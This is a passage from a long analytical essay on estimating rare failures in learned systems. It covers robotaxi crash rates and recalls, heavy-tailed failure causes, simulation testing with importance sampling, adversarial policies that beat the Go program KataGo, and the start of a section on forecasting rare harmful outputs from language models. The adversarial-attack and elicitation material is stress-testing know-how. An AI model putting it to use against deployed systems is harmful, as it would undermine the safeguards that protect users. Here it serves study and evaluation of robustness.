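Pooling cities can hide differences in the same way. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, so a single percentage can't reliably predict the reduction in a new city. Results can also look better than the evidence supports in a city where Waymo has driven relatively few miles. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about two over the 8.6 million miles Waymo drove. If Waymo's cars had serious crashes at the same rate as human drivers, they would still have a 15% chance of having none over that distance. Waymo has also had none in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten, so luck is not a plausible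 explanation there.

The result applies even less to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared early driverless services in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. Waymo crashed less often per mile than the human drivers, while its competitor Cruise crashed significantly more often. Waymo's record would have been a poor predictor of Cruise's, even in the same city.

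### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla publishes how many miles its customers drive per crash while using its driver-assistance software. Drivers must watch the road and take over when necessary, so the figure measures the software and the driver together. A crash happens only if the software makes a dangerous mistake and the driver fails to correct it. If drivers catch 99 of every 100 of these mistakes, the same software would crash 100 times as often without a driver watching.

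The mix of roads can distort the comparison even if the software has no effect on safety. Suppose that people crash four times per million miles on city streets and once per million on freeways. If 30% of ordinary driving is on freeways, the average is 3.1 crashes per million miles. If drivers use the software mainly on freeways, so that freeways make up 80% of its miles, the average is 1.6, and the software appears to nearly halve the crash rate. A fair comparison would need crashes and miles for each type of road, with and without the software, for otherwise similar drivers and cars.

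Tesla's robotaxis would allow a more direct comparison with Waymo, but Electrek reported in July 2026 that they had driven only 380,000 miles without supervision. Even if they had no crashes over that distance, the 95% upper bound on their crash rate would be 7.9 per million miles, about twice the human rate in the IIHS study. Tesla also redacts most of the important information in its federal crash reports, according to Understanding AI.

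## Rare situations that a good crash rate did not reveal

A crash rate averages over all of a fleet's driving, most of which is in ordinary traffic. A car can therefore have a low crash rate and still fail every time it encounters a particular rare situation. Cruise and Waymo, which ran the first large driverless taxi services in the United States, both discovered failures of this kind after publishing favourable comparisons with human drivers.

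### The Cruise crash of October 2023

In 2023 Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, reported that its cars had collided less often over their first million driverless miles than human drivers would have in similar conditions. Chen and Shladover later found that Cruise's cars crashed more often than human ride-hail drivers. But even a more accurate crash rate would not have helped anyone foresee what happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023.

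That evening a human driver hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*). It stopped, lost track of her and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. According to Cruise's recall filing, the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so it tried to move out of traffic instead of staying where it was. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, because a stopped car blocks the road, but it is dangerous when someone is under the car.

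Cruise estimated in the same filing that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in a million miles is about 1% to 10%. A million miles provides little evidence about serious injuries anyway. Even if there had been none, the rule of three would have put the upper bound on their rate at three per million miles, about 14 times the human rate in Waymo's benchmark.

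The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It considered the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information, so the suspension was a judgement on the company's conduct as well as its software.

Koopman and Widen object to the company presenting the crash as an unforeseeable freak event. The exact sequence was very unusual, but a car that has just hit a pedestrian should not move until it has located that person. An engineer could have written that requirement without foreseeing that another car would hit the pedestrian first.

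### Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026

American carmakers must file a recall when they find a safety defect, even if the remedy is a software update that the cars download. Waymo filed five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 over situations that its cars handled badly:

| Situation | Filed | Vehicles | Events behind the recall | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 police citations, September to November 2025 | No collisions |
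| Flooded roads | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | 1, on 20 April 2026 | None mentioned (the car was empty) |
| Freeway construction zones | 2 July 2026 | 3,871 | 13, in April and May 2026 | None mentioned |
| Closed freeway lanes | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | 11, in October and November 2026 | No collisions or injuries |
| Police hand signals | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | 1, on 8 May 2026 | One collision |

The school-bus fault came from two features that had each seemed reasonable. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had long included a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus was in the bus's way,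 and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. The first known case was on 22 September.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report about a Waymo that came out of a side street and passed in front of a stopped school bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's engineers identified the fault the same month, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November.

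The update did not end the violations. The school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 violations and said at least five came after Waymo claimed to have fixed the problem, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents under review happened after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

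The flood recall followed a single event. An empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The software responded wrongly to a hazard the sensors had detected. By then Waymo's cars had driven well over 200 million driverless miles. The company immediately restricted service at times and places with a higher risk of flooding while it worked on a permanent remedy.

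The construction-zone recall involved two different mistakes. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the Bay Area events to software that failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up as it approached the works and that he thought he was going to die (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo suspended freeway trips, updated the software and resumed the trips on 25 June.

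*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymos entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. A day after three cars drove into an active construction zone, another drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic. The California DMV called Waymo's freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide.

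The last recall did involve a crash, according to the filing summarised in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). A police officer was directing traffic by hand and signalled a Waymo to stop, which it did. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Waymo completed an update for this fault on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

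Only one of the 38 events in the table was a collision, so the other 37 did not count toward Waymo's crash rate. Koopman and Widen describe the same gap in earlier robotaxi services. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work, for example by stopping in the way. Nobody proved that any of these cases harmed a person, but delaying a fire engine is dangerous, and a crash count would omit the delay. Koopman and Widen also note that NHTSA has not traditionally weighed a specific defect against a vehicle's overall safety record, so a company can have an excellent overall record and still have to recall its whole fleet.

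### How an average hides a rare situation

The overall failure rate is a weighted sum. If situation i makes up a share sᵢ of everything the system meets, and the system fails in it with probability fᵢ, then

failure rate = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + s₃f₃ + …

Each fᵢ is at most 1, so a situation can add no more to the failure rate than its share of the total. A situation that makes up a millionth of the total adds at most a millionth, even if the system fails in it every time.

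Suppose a system has that weakness and also fails in 100 of every million other situations, for a total of 101 failures per million. In a test of a million situations, the failure count would vary by about 10 from chance alone, so nobody would notice the extra failure. A test of 100,000 situations would have a 90% chance of not including the rare situation.

The company then expands to a new city, where the situation makes up a thousandth of the total:

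| Per million situations | Old city | New city |
|---|---|---|
| Times the rare situation occurs | 1 | 1,000 |
| Failures in it | 1 | 1,000 |
| All other failures | 100 | 100 |
| Total failures | 101 | 1,100 |

The rare situation now causes a thousand times as many failures, and the total rises elevenfold, although the software has not changed. Moving to a new kind of road can have the same effect. When Waymo expanded its freeway service in 2025, its cars came across closed ramps and lanes that they had rarely or never encountered with passengers on city streets.

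Training has the same weakness, because it normally adjusts the software to reduce the average error over a large set of examples. If each example counts equally and is either right or wrong, learning to handle the rare situation perfectly lowers the average error by one in a million. A change that did this but caused two new mistakes per million elsewhere would raise the average error, so training would tend not to make it. Developers can give rare examples extra weight, but they first have to know which ones matter.

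The sum also gives every failure equal weight. To measure risk, we have to multiply each term by a third factor, the amount of harm the failure does. If the one rare failure kills someone and the other 100 only scrape paintwork, the rare one makes up about 1% of the failures in the old city but nearly all of the risk.

### Ten causes or a hundred thousand

Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that a company may never get far by finding and repairing rare failures one by one as its cars drive, because driving has a heavy tail. This means that very many situations, each very rare, together make up a large share of the risk.

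Consider two systems. The first has ten causes of failure, each of which occurs once per million miles. The second has 100,000 causes, each of which occurs once per 10 billion miles. Their total failure rates are the same:

10 × 1/1,000,000 = 100,000 × 1/10,000,000,000 = 1 failure per 100,000 miles.

Suppose the developers repair each cause perfectly the first time it produces a failure. A cause with rate r has a chance of e^(−rM) of not having appeared after M miles, so that is also the share of the original failure rate that should remain:

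| Miles driven | Ten causes | 100,000 causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37% | 99.99% |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 99.9% |
| 100 million | practically none | 99% |
| 1 billion | practically none | 90% |
| 10 billion | practically none | 37% |

After 10 million miles, the first system almost certainly has no causes of failure left. The second system's developers have made about 100 repairs, ten times as many as the first's, but have reduced its failure rate by only 0.1%. Halving the rate would take 6.9 billion miles, or about 35 years at Waymo's recent pace. Littlewood and Strigini saw a milder form of this slowdown in conventional software.

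A road could hold 100,000 separate ways to fail because, in Koopman's explanation, many difficult situations are new combinations of familiar things. Any reasonable training set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a construction worker is holding the sign's pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. Twenty yes-or-no details of this kind can combine in more than a million ways.

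Koopman's team tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain and no construction zones. He therefore defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, even if it is common on the road. Under that definition, rarity is a poor excuse for the failure, since people wear yellow jackets on building sites every day.

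The strongest objection to the arithmetic is that it treats every cause as separate. A learned system may generalise, so that training on one flooded street also improves its behaviour on others. Suppose the 100,000 causes form 1,000 groups of 100, and one repair fixes a whole group. Repairs made over ten million miles would then cut the failure rate by 9.5% instead of 0.1%, but the rate would still fall far more slowly than for the system with ten causes.

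Repairs may also be less effective than assumed in the arithmetic. Koopman cites a Wired report about a school district that tried, without success, to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He suspects, but cannot show, that such repairs are harder when a single learned system handles everything from camera images to steering, because engineers cannot easily tell which training examples would remove an unwanted behavior.

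Koopman thinks that catching enough rare cases to make the remaining risk acceptable is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. He gives no measured distribution of causes, so the figures above show only what would happen if that distribution had a heavy tail. How closely a particular fleet resembles the second system would have to be measured.

### Estimating what has not appeared yet

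Developers can partly answer that question from their own logs. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a method during their wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate says that

chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / total observations.

The reasoning is short. Suppose type i turns up with probability pᵢ at each observation. It is still unseen after n observations with probability (1 − pᵢ)^n. The chance that the next observation is of a new type is therefore, on average, the sum over all types of

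pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n.

The expected number of types seen exactly once in n observations is the sum of npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), which is the chance that the next observation after the first n − 1 is of a new type. For a large log, one observation more or less makes no practical difference. Estimating this chance from the number of types seen once doesn't require knowing how many types exist or how common each one is.

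The estimate distinguishes the two systems in the last example. If nobody repairs anything, each has about 100 failures in 10 million miles, so their failure rates look identical. In the first system, each of the ten causes has produced about ten failures, so almost certainly none has appeared just once, and the estimate is zero. In the second, nearly every failure has a different cause, so the estimate is close to 100%, and the next failure will almost certainly be of a kind the developers have never seen.

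In practice developers make repairs, and a repaired cause does not recur to be counted again. They could instead count the types of situation their cars encounter, whether or not the cars handle them well. Suppose a fleet has logged a million encounters, and 50 types appear only once. The chance that the next encounter is of a new type is then about 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000. If the fleet has 100,000 encounters a day, it should expect about five of a new type tomorrow.

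Those five might be unusual Halloween costumes, or one of them might be a person trapped under the car. The Good-Turing estimate gives a limit on how often new situations occur, and the system can't fail in new situations more often than it encounters them. But a limit of 1 in 20,000 encounters is far too weak for anyone concerned about deaths. To estimate harm, an assessor would also need to know how often the system fails in new situations and how bad those failures are, and a log of past encounters contains no examples of either.

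The estimate also depends on how the analyst divides encounters into types. The Cruise crash was new if its type is "pedestrian thrown by another car and now underneath this one", but if its type is "collision with a pedestrian", it belonged to a category that engineers had certainly considered. When the types are so fine that every encounter is unique, the estimate is always 100%, and when they are very broad, it is always near zero. Like the rule of three, the estimate applies only if future encounters come from the same mix as those in the log, so it cannot predict how often new types will appear in a new city or a first winter.

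### Repairing a whole fleet at once

Defenders of driverless cars point out that a company can correct all its cars together, whereas one teenager learning not to drive into floodwater doesn't teach other teenagers. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars within two weeks of starting to roll out its first school-bus fix. It can also keep its cars away from a danger before it has a fix, more quickly and completely than any authority could restrict human drivers. It did this with flood-prone roads on the day of the event and later with freeways.

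This is a real advantage, and it helps most with faults that recur often enough to be noticed and are simple enough to fix. It helps much less with a heavy tail of rare causes, because the company learns about each one only after a failure. Koopman adds that aviation did not become so safe by waiting for aircraft to crash. He wants companies to act the first time they see a new problem, even if it caused no harm, and to look for problems that have not yet occurred.

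Repairs to a learned system can also fail. The school-bus violations continued after Waymo's update, and Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes at least 11 times in the autumn, after a June update for construction zones. The autumn cases may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that affect the software, but they would look like the same mistake to a road worker.

Because the cars share software, a fault can reach all of them, just as a repair can. The August 2025 release gave the school-bus fault to the entire fleet. The 13 construction-zone events happened on only three days, with five cars making the mistake on one day and seven on another. Thirteen human drivers would rarely all misread roadworks like that. The events were not independent, so calculations that assume independence would understate how much the number of events could vary from month to month. A bad release or an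 unusual day can produce many failures before anyone has time to react.

### What human drivers do in strange situations

People also fail in rare situations, and Koopman and Widen acknowledge that human drivers make every kind of mistake on their list. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an example. On 12 January 2026 a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The Waymo and five vehicles driven by people then passed the bus illegally.

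Comparisons of crash rates already count human failures in rare situations, as a fair comparison must. The human benchmark includes drivers who misread roadworks or panicked in a flood, and Waymo's count includes any injury crashes that strange situations caused over 271 million miles. A heavy tail does not bias that comparison. The two imaginary systems had the same failure rate, and a long enough test would measure it correctly for both. So the recalls do not overturn the finding that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where they have driven. But they weaken any claim that the same crash rate will hold on freeways or in a new climate, and they show that serious faults can persist for millions of miles without affecting that rate.

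People also tend to fail differently. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan recalls his first encounter with the police manoeuvre that the Waymo tried to pass, in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across every lane to hold back traffic. He had never heard of it and was confused, so he slowed down and stayed behind. Koopman thinks this is typical. People often sense that something is wrong before they understand it, and they reduce the danger while they work out what to do. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the 2023 crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

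Robotaxi companies try to supply this ability through remote assistants, who answer cars' requests for guidance. Koopman regards this as an admission that the software cannot handle rare situations alone. He has no objection if it works, but the car must first detect that it needs help, and learned systems tend to be overconfident in situations they were not trained for. A car that fails to detect a lane closure may drive into the closed lane without requesting help. Even when a car does request help, the assistant must understand the scene, have enough time and control to resolve the problem, and give the right answer.

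The Waymo in Austin stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

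## Searching for rare failures in simulated traffic and in the game of Go

A road test reveals a rare failure only if the situation that triggers it comes up during the test. Developers can instead make dangerous situations more common in a simulator, then correct the measured failure rate for the added danger. They can also search for any failure, without estimating how often it would occur in ordinary use. The first method is common for self-driving cars, and some of the clearest results from the second come from the board game Go.

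### Correcting for extra danger

Suppose a simulated car crashes in a fraction p of runs. As in road tests, a count of x crashes varies by chance by about √x, so measuring the rate to within 10% takes about 100 crashes. The number of runs needed is therefore

n = 100/p.

If p is one in a million, the tester needs 100 million runs, and nearly all of them will be uneventful.

Importance sampling reduces this number. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in ordinary traffic, and q(x) its probability in the test. The tester chooses q to make dangerous situations far more common, and counts each failure in situation x as p(x)/q(x) failures. Since q(x) × p(x)/q(x) = p(x), situation x contributes the same amount on average as it would in ordinary traffic.

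For example, suppose the car crashes only when another car cuts in very close. This happens in one run in 100,000, and the car crashes in a tenth of those cases, so p is one in a million. The tester makes half the runs close cut-ins and leaves the other half as ordinary traffic. Cut-ins are now 50,000 times too common, so each crash counts as 1/50,000. In 2,000 runs there will be about 1,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes, and the estimate is

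100 × (1/50,000) / 2,000 = 1 in a million.

The error is again about 10%, with 2,000 runs instead of 100 million.

Choosing q is difficult because the tester doesn't yet know where the failures are. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the most efficient choice, which is to sample each situation in proportion to p(x) times the square root of the chance of failing in it. A tester who already knew those chances would have little need for the test, so in practice testers have to guess or learn them.

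*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes an alternative called subset simulation, which splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose one run in 100 brings two cars within two seconds of a collision, one in 100 of those runs brings them within one second, and one in 100 of those ends in a crash. The crash rate is then one in a million, but the tester only has to measure rates of one in 100. Uesato and colleagues point out that such methods need a graded score, such as the time to a collision, and do not work well when a test shows only whether the system failed.

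### Simulated drivers trained to cause crashes

Feng, Sun and colleagues (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023) trained a neural network to set when a car near the one under test should make a dangerous move, and with what probability. The rest of the time, the surrounding cars drive as real people do in recorded traffic. Ten times a second, each can change lanes or pick one of 31 levels of acceleration or braking. If a human driver would cut in at some moment with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the network raises that to 1 in 10, that moment multiplies the weight of the run by 1/1,000.

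The network learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a reward. This normally fails for rare events, because almost all driving is uneventful and provides no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues therefore discarded every moment at which no crash was possible in the next second or so, which removed 99.3% of the data in one experiment. A network trained on the rest learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

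The table shows how many tests they needed to measure the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m of two-lane highway, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| 25 km of three-lane highway, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| German roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
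| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the two-lane highway, the trained traffic made crashes about 20,000 times as frequent but reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of only 2,100. Unequal weights cancelled much of the benefit. When a few heavily weighted crashes dominate the total, the tester needs more crashes to get a stable answer, in this case about 290 instead of 30.

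Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic, and the two crash rates agreed. Those ordinary tests would have produced only about 37 crashes, too few to detect a difference much smaller than 30%. In the track tests, a real car drove on an empty track and reacted to simulated traffic. Nobody can put a real car through 25 million test drives, so the two track results have no equivalent check.

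### Learning from earlier failures

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used a system's training history to estimate where it would fail. One of their systems controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After 300,000 training attempts, it fell about once in every 110,000. A tester who ran another 300,000 attempts would still have had a 6% or 7% chance of seeing no falls.

Earlier in training, however, the system had fallen often. Uesato and colleagues used records from that period to train a predictor that estimates the chance of a fall from a given starting position. To find a failure, they drew many starting positions at random and ran the system only from the one the predictor rated most dangerous. To estimate a failure rate, they used the predictor to choose q. They did the same with a car in a driving game, where hitting a wall counted as a failure.

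| Attempts needed | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| One failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Failure rate to within a factor of 3, driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Failure rate to within a factor of 3, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, the predictor made finding one failure about 3,100 times more efficient, but estimating the failure rate only 34 times more efficient. A search for one failure can concentrate on the positions with the highest predicted risk, while an estimate of the rate has to account for failures of every kind.

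Uesato and colleagues assume that the weaker versions failed in ways related to how the finished one fails. They also tried repeating the situations that had caused failures in training. In one of the humanoid tests this found no failures, because the system had learned to handle those positions, though it still fell from others.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied similar methods to an autonomous truck's driving system. It tested the system in a simulated highway cut-in, with errors added to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. Two learned search methods found failures where random testing found none. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling to estimate the probability of rare outputs from language models.

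### Missing a whole kind of crash

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average as long as q includes every situation that can cause a failure, but in practice that guarantee can be of little use.

Suppose the car in the cut-in example has a second weakness, unknown to the tester, such as vehicles reversing out of driveways, and that it also causes one crash per million runs of ordinary traffic. The true rate is then two in a million. Of the tester's 2,000 runs, 1,000 are still ordinary traffic, so the chance of seeing a reversing crash is about 1 in 1,000. The other 999 times, the tester reports a rate of one in a million, half the true rate, with an error of 10%. When a reversing crash does appear, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 1 in 1,000, which is 500 times too high. The estimates average to the true rate over many repetitions, but almost every tester who uses the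 method once will report about half the true rate and see no sign of the mistake in the results.

Feng and colleagues ran into a version of this problem in an earlier design, where the network gathered its training data from the same dangerous traffic it was learning to produce. The resulting test underestimated the crash rate, even though the growing frequency of crashes during training had looked like progress. They solved the problem by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed policy. They could detect the error only by comparing the estimate with the result from ordinary traffic, a result that importance sampling is supposed to make unnecessary.

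Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method will often underestimate the failure rate if the predictor overlooks some failures. They suggest also running random tests, and using the estimate from those tests instead if they produce several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it guards only against overlooking failures that are fairly common.

### The limits of the simulator

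Even a perfect q gives only the failure rate in the simulator. If close cut-ins happen three times as often as the tester assumes, the true crash rate in the example is three in a million, and more simulation will not reveal the error.

The assumed p(x) is least certain for the situations that matter most, because recordings of ordinary driving contain very few of them. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) therefore gives simulated human drivers a probability of making each kind of mistake, and adjusts those probabilities until each type of crash is about as common as in real statistics. The method assumes that crashes increase in proportion to the probability of the mistake that causes them, which is true only for small changes, so the adjustment has to proceed in steps. The simulated people end up crashing about as often as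 real ones, but a self-driving car may crash for reasons that people don't. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) instead uses records of real crashes to guide how simulated drivers behave as a collision develops, because its authors consider existing simulations of dangerous traffic biased in both the drivers' behaviour and the mix of situations.

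Some situations are missing from the simulation altogether. Feng and colleagues mention a standard six-layer description of driving, but their tests vary only two layers, the shape of the road and the movements of surrounding vehicles. The tests leave out weather and temporary changes to the road. Two of Waymo's recalls in 2026 concerned flooded roads and construction zones, and a simulator without water or traffic cones gives both situations a probability of zero.

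Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that checking a simulator is as hard as checking the car. Suppose a simulator predicts the accident rate of one version of the driving software almost perfectly. The developer then changes the software, and once in 100 million times the new version does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The old version never did this, so nobody had a reason to model how people would react, and the simulator will miss these accidents. This is a strong argument against using simulation alone to establish a rate as low as one in a billion. The argument matters less when developers use a simulator to find faults, since they can examine each failure and judge whether it could happen on a real road.

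Testers have to examine the failures they find in simulation. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticises studies that make other vehicles behave so extremely that the car under test could not have avoided a crash, and then count the crash as the car's failure. In one set of scenarios, only 4 were distinct, and another 48 repeated them with changes to objects that did not affect the car's driving.

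### Beating KataGo

Testing a Go program doesn't require assumptions about a simulated world, because the rules define the game completely. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a free program that learned mainly by playing against itself, plays far better than any human. It examines possible continuations before each move, and plays better the more positions it examines. It is already superhuman at 64 positions per move.

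Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It follows the normal rules, but during training it could use a copy of KataGo to predict the replies to its moves. The first program trained this way got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Its training took 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead.

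Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing early, and the first opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games. So they trained another, using 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Against KataGo with the new rule, it won all 1,048 games when KataGo used no lookahead and 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Even when the original KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, it lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until about a move before it lost the ring.

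The new opponent is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned its strategy from its games and, without a computer's help, used that strategy to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo account on a public server.

### Repairs and new attacks

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the opponent that had been winning nearly every game won none of 50 against the retrained KataGo, which examined only 32 positions per move. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the opponent's chance of winning was about 6%, but this bound applied only to that version of the opponent. After Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further against the retrained KataGo, it won 47% of 400 games, even though KataGo was now examining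 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three ways of defending Go programs. They tested later versions of KataGo that had trained on more ring positions. They put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and repair, in which it learned to beat each new opponent before the next one trained against it. They also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the usual kind was to blame. A newly trained opponent beat each of them often:

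| Program under attack | Positions per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attacks were variations on the ring. To a human player the differences are minor and the defence is much the same each time, but the programs had learned to resist particular rings, not rings in general. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack that gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. This attack beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

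The repairs made attackers win less often or need more computing power. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, and they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe. In their nine rounds, though, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

### Rates and worst cases

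A failure rate weights each situation by how often it occurs, so it holds only while those frequencies stay the same. The worst case is the highest chance of failure in any one situation, however rare. An opponent replaces p(x) by choosing the situations that work best against the system. In ordinary games, the ring positions were so rare that they had almost no effect on KataGo's failure rate, and its many users apparently never exploited them in the three years after its release. After Wang and colleagues published the attack, other people used it to beat several top Go programs. These losses came from a change in p(x), with no change to the programs. Importance sampling could not have predicted them, because its weights would have come from the old p(x).

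Other drivers make mistakes, but very few are trying to make a robotaxi crash, so its crash rate is meaningful. A search of traffic situations can find crashes that depend on coincidences too unlikely to ever happen, so Uesato and colleagues limit their search to situations that can occur in the system's normal environment. The worst case matters most when someone gains from causing a failure and can keep trying.

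Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier settings for building a robust system, because the programs are far better than people, each turn offers a limited set of moves, and training already consists of playing against an opponent. Neither argument establishes how vulnerable other learned systems are, but the KataGo results show that a system can perform extremely well on average and still make mistakes that an amateur would avoid.

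### When a search finds nothing

A successful search proves that a weakness exists. An unsuccessful one is hard to interpret. Suppose an assessor gives even odds that a system has a serious weakness, and that a search would find it, if it exists, with probability d. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the weakness exists is

(1 − d) / (2 − d).

Suppose a search has probability d of finding a weakness if one exists. If the chance of a weakness was 50% before the search and the search finds nothing, that chance falls to 9% when d = 0.9, but only to 47% when d = 0.1. Without knowing d, we can't tell how far it should fall. Random testing is a special case because d can be calculated from the failure rate and the number of trials, as in the rule of three. A cleverer search may be far more likely to find a weakness, but there is usually no formula for how much more likely.

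Testers can estimate d by trying a search on systems with known weaknesses. The method of Wang and colleagues found a successful attack on every Go program that Tseng and colleagues tried to defend. But a single run can mislead. After nine rounds of repair, KataGo lost 81% of games to one new opponent when it examined 512 positions per move, but the opponent's win rate stalled at 4% when KataGo examined 4,096. Someone who had run only that search might have concluded that KataGo was nearly safe at 4,096 positions or more. But another opponent, trained with the same method from a different starting point, won 42% of games against the same program at 65,536.

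Similarly, the versions of KataGo from the fifth, sixth and eighth of the nine rounds seemed hard to beat because the opponents trained against them did poorly. The last opponent then beat all three, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier opponents had got stuck on bad strategies. *GPT-Red* (2026) found that some programs trained to attack language models likewise settled on a narrow class of attacks and stopped exploring others.

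## Forecasting rare language-model behaviour from small tests

People use language models so heavily that a failure too rare to appear in a test may still happen many times a day. Suppose a developer tries 100,000 prompts and sees no failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a billion conversations a day would include 30,000 failures.

Searches like the ones that beat KataGo can uncover failures, but they don't measure how often ordinary users will run into them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure how close a model comes to failing on each test query, then extrapolate from the closest calls to a much larger number of queries.

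### Elicitation probability

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same query may therefore get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single sampled answer shows a given behaviour.

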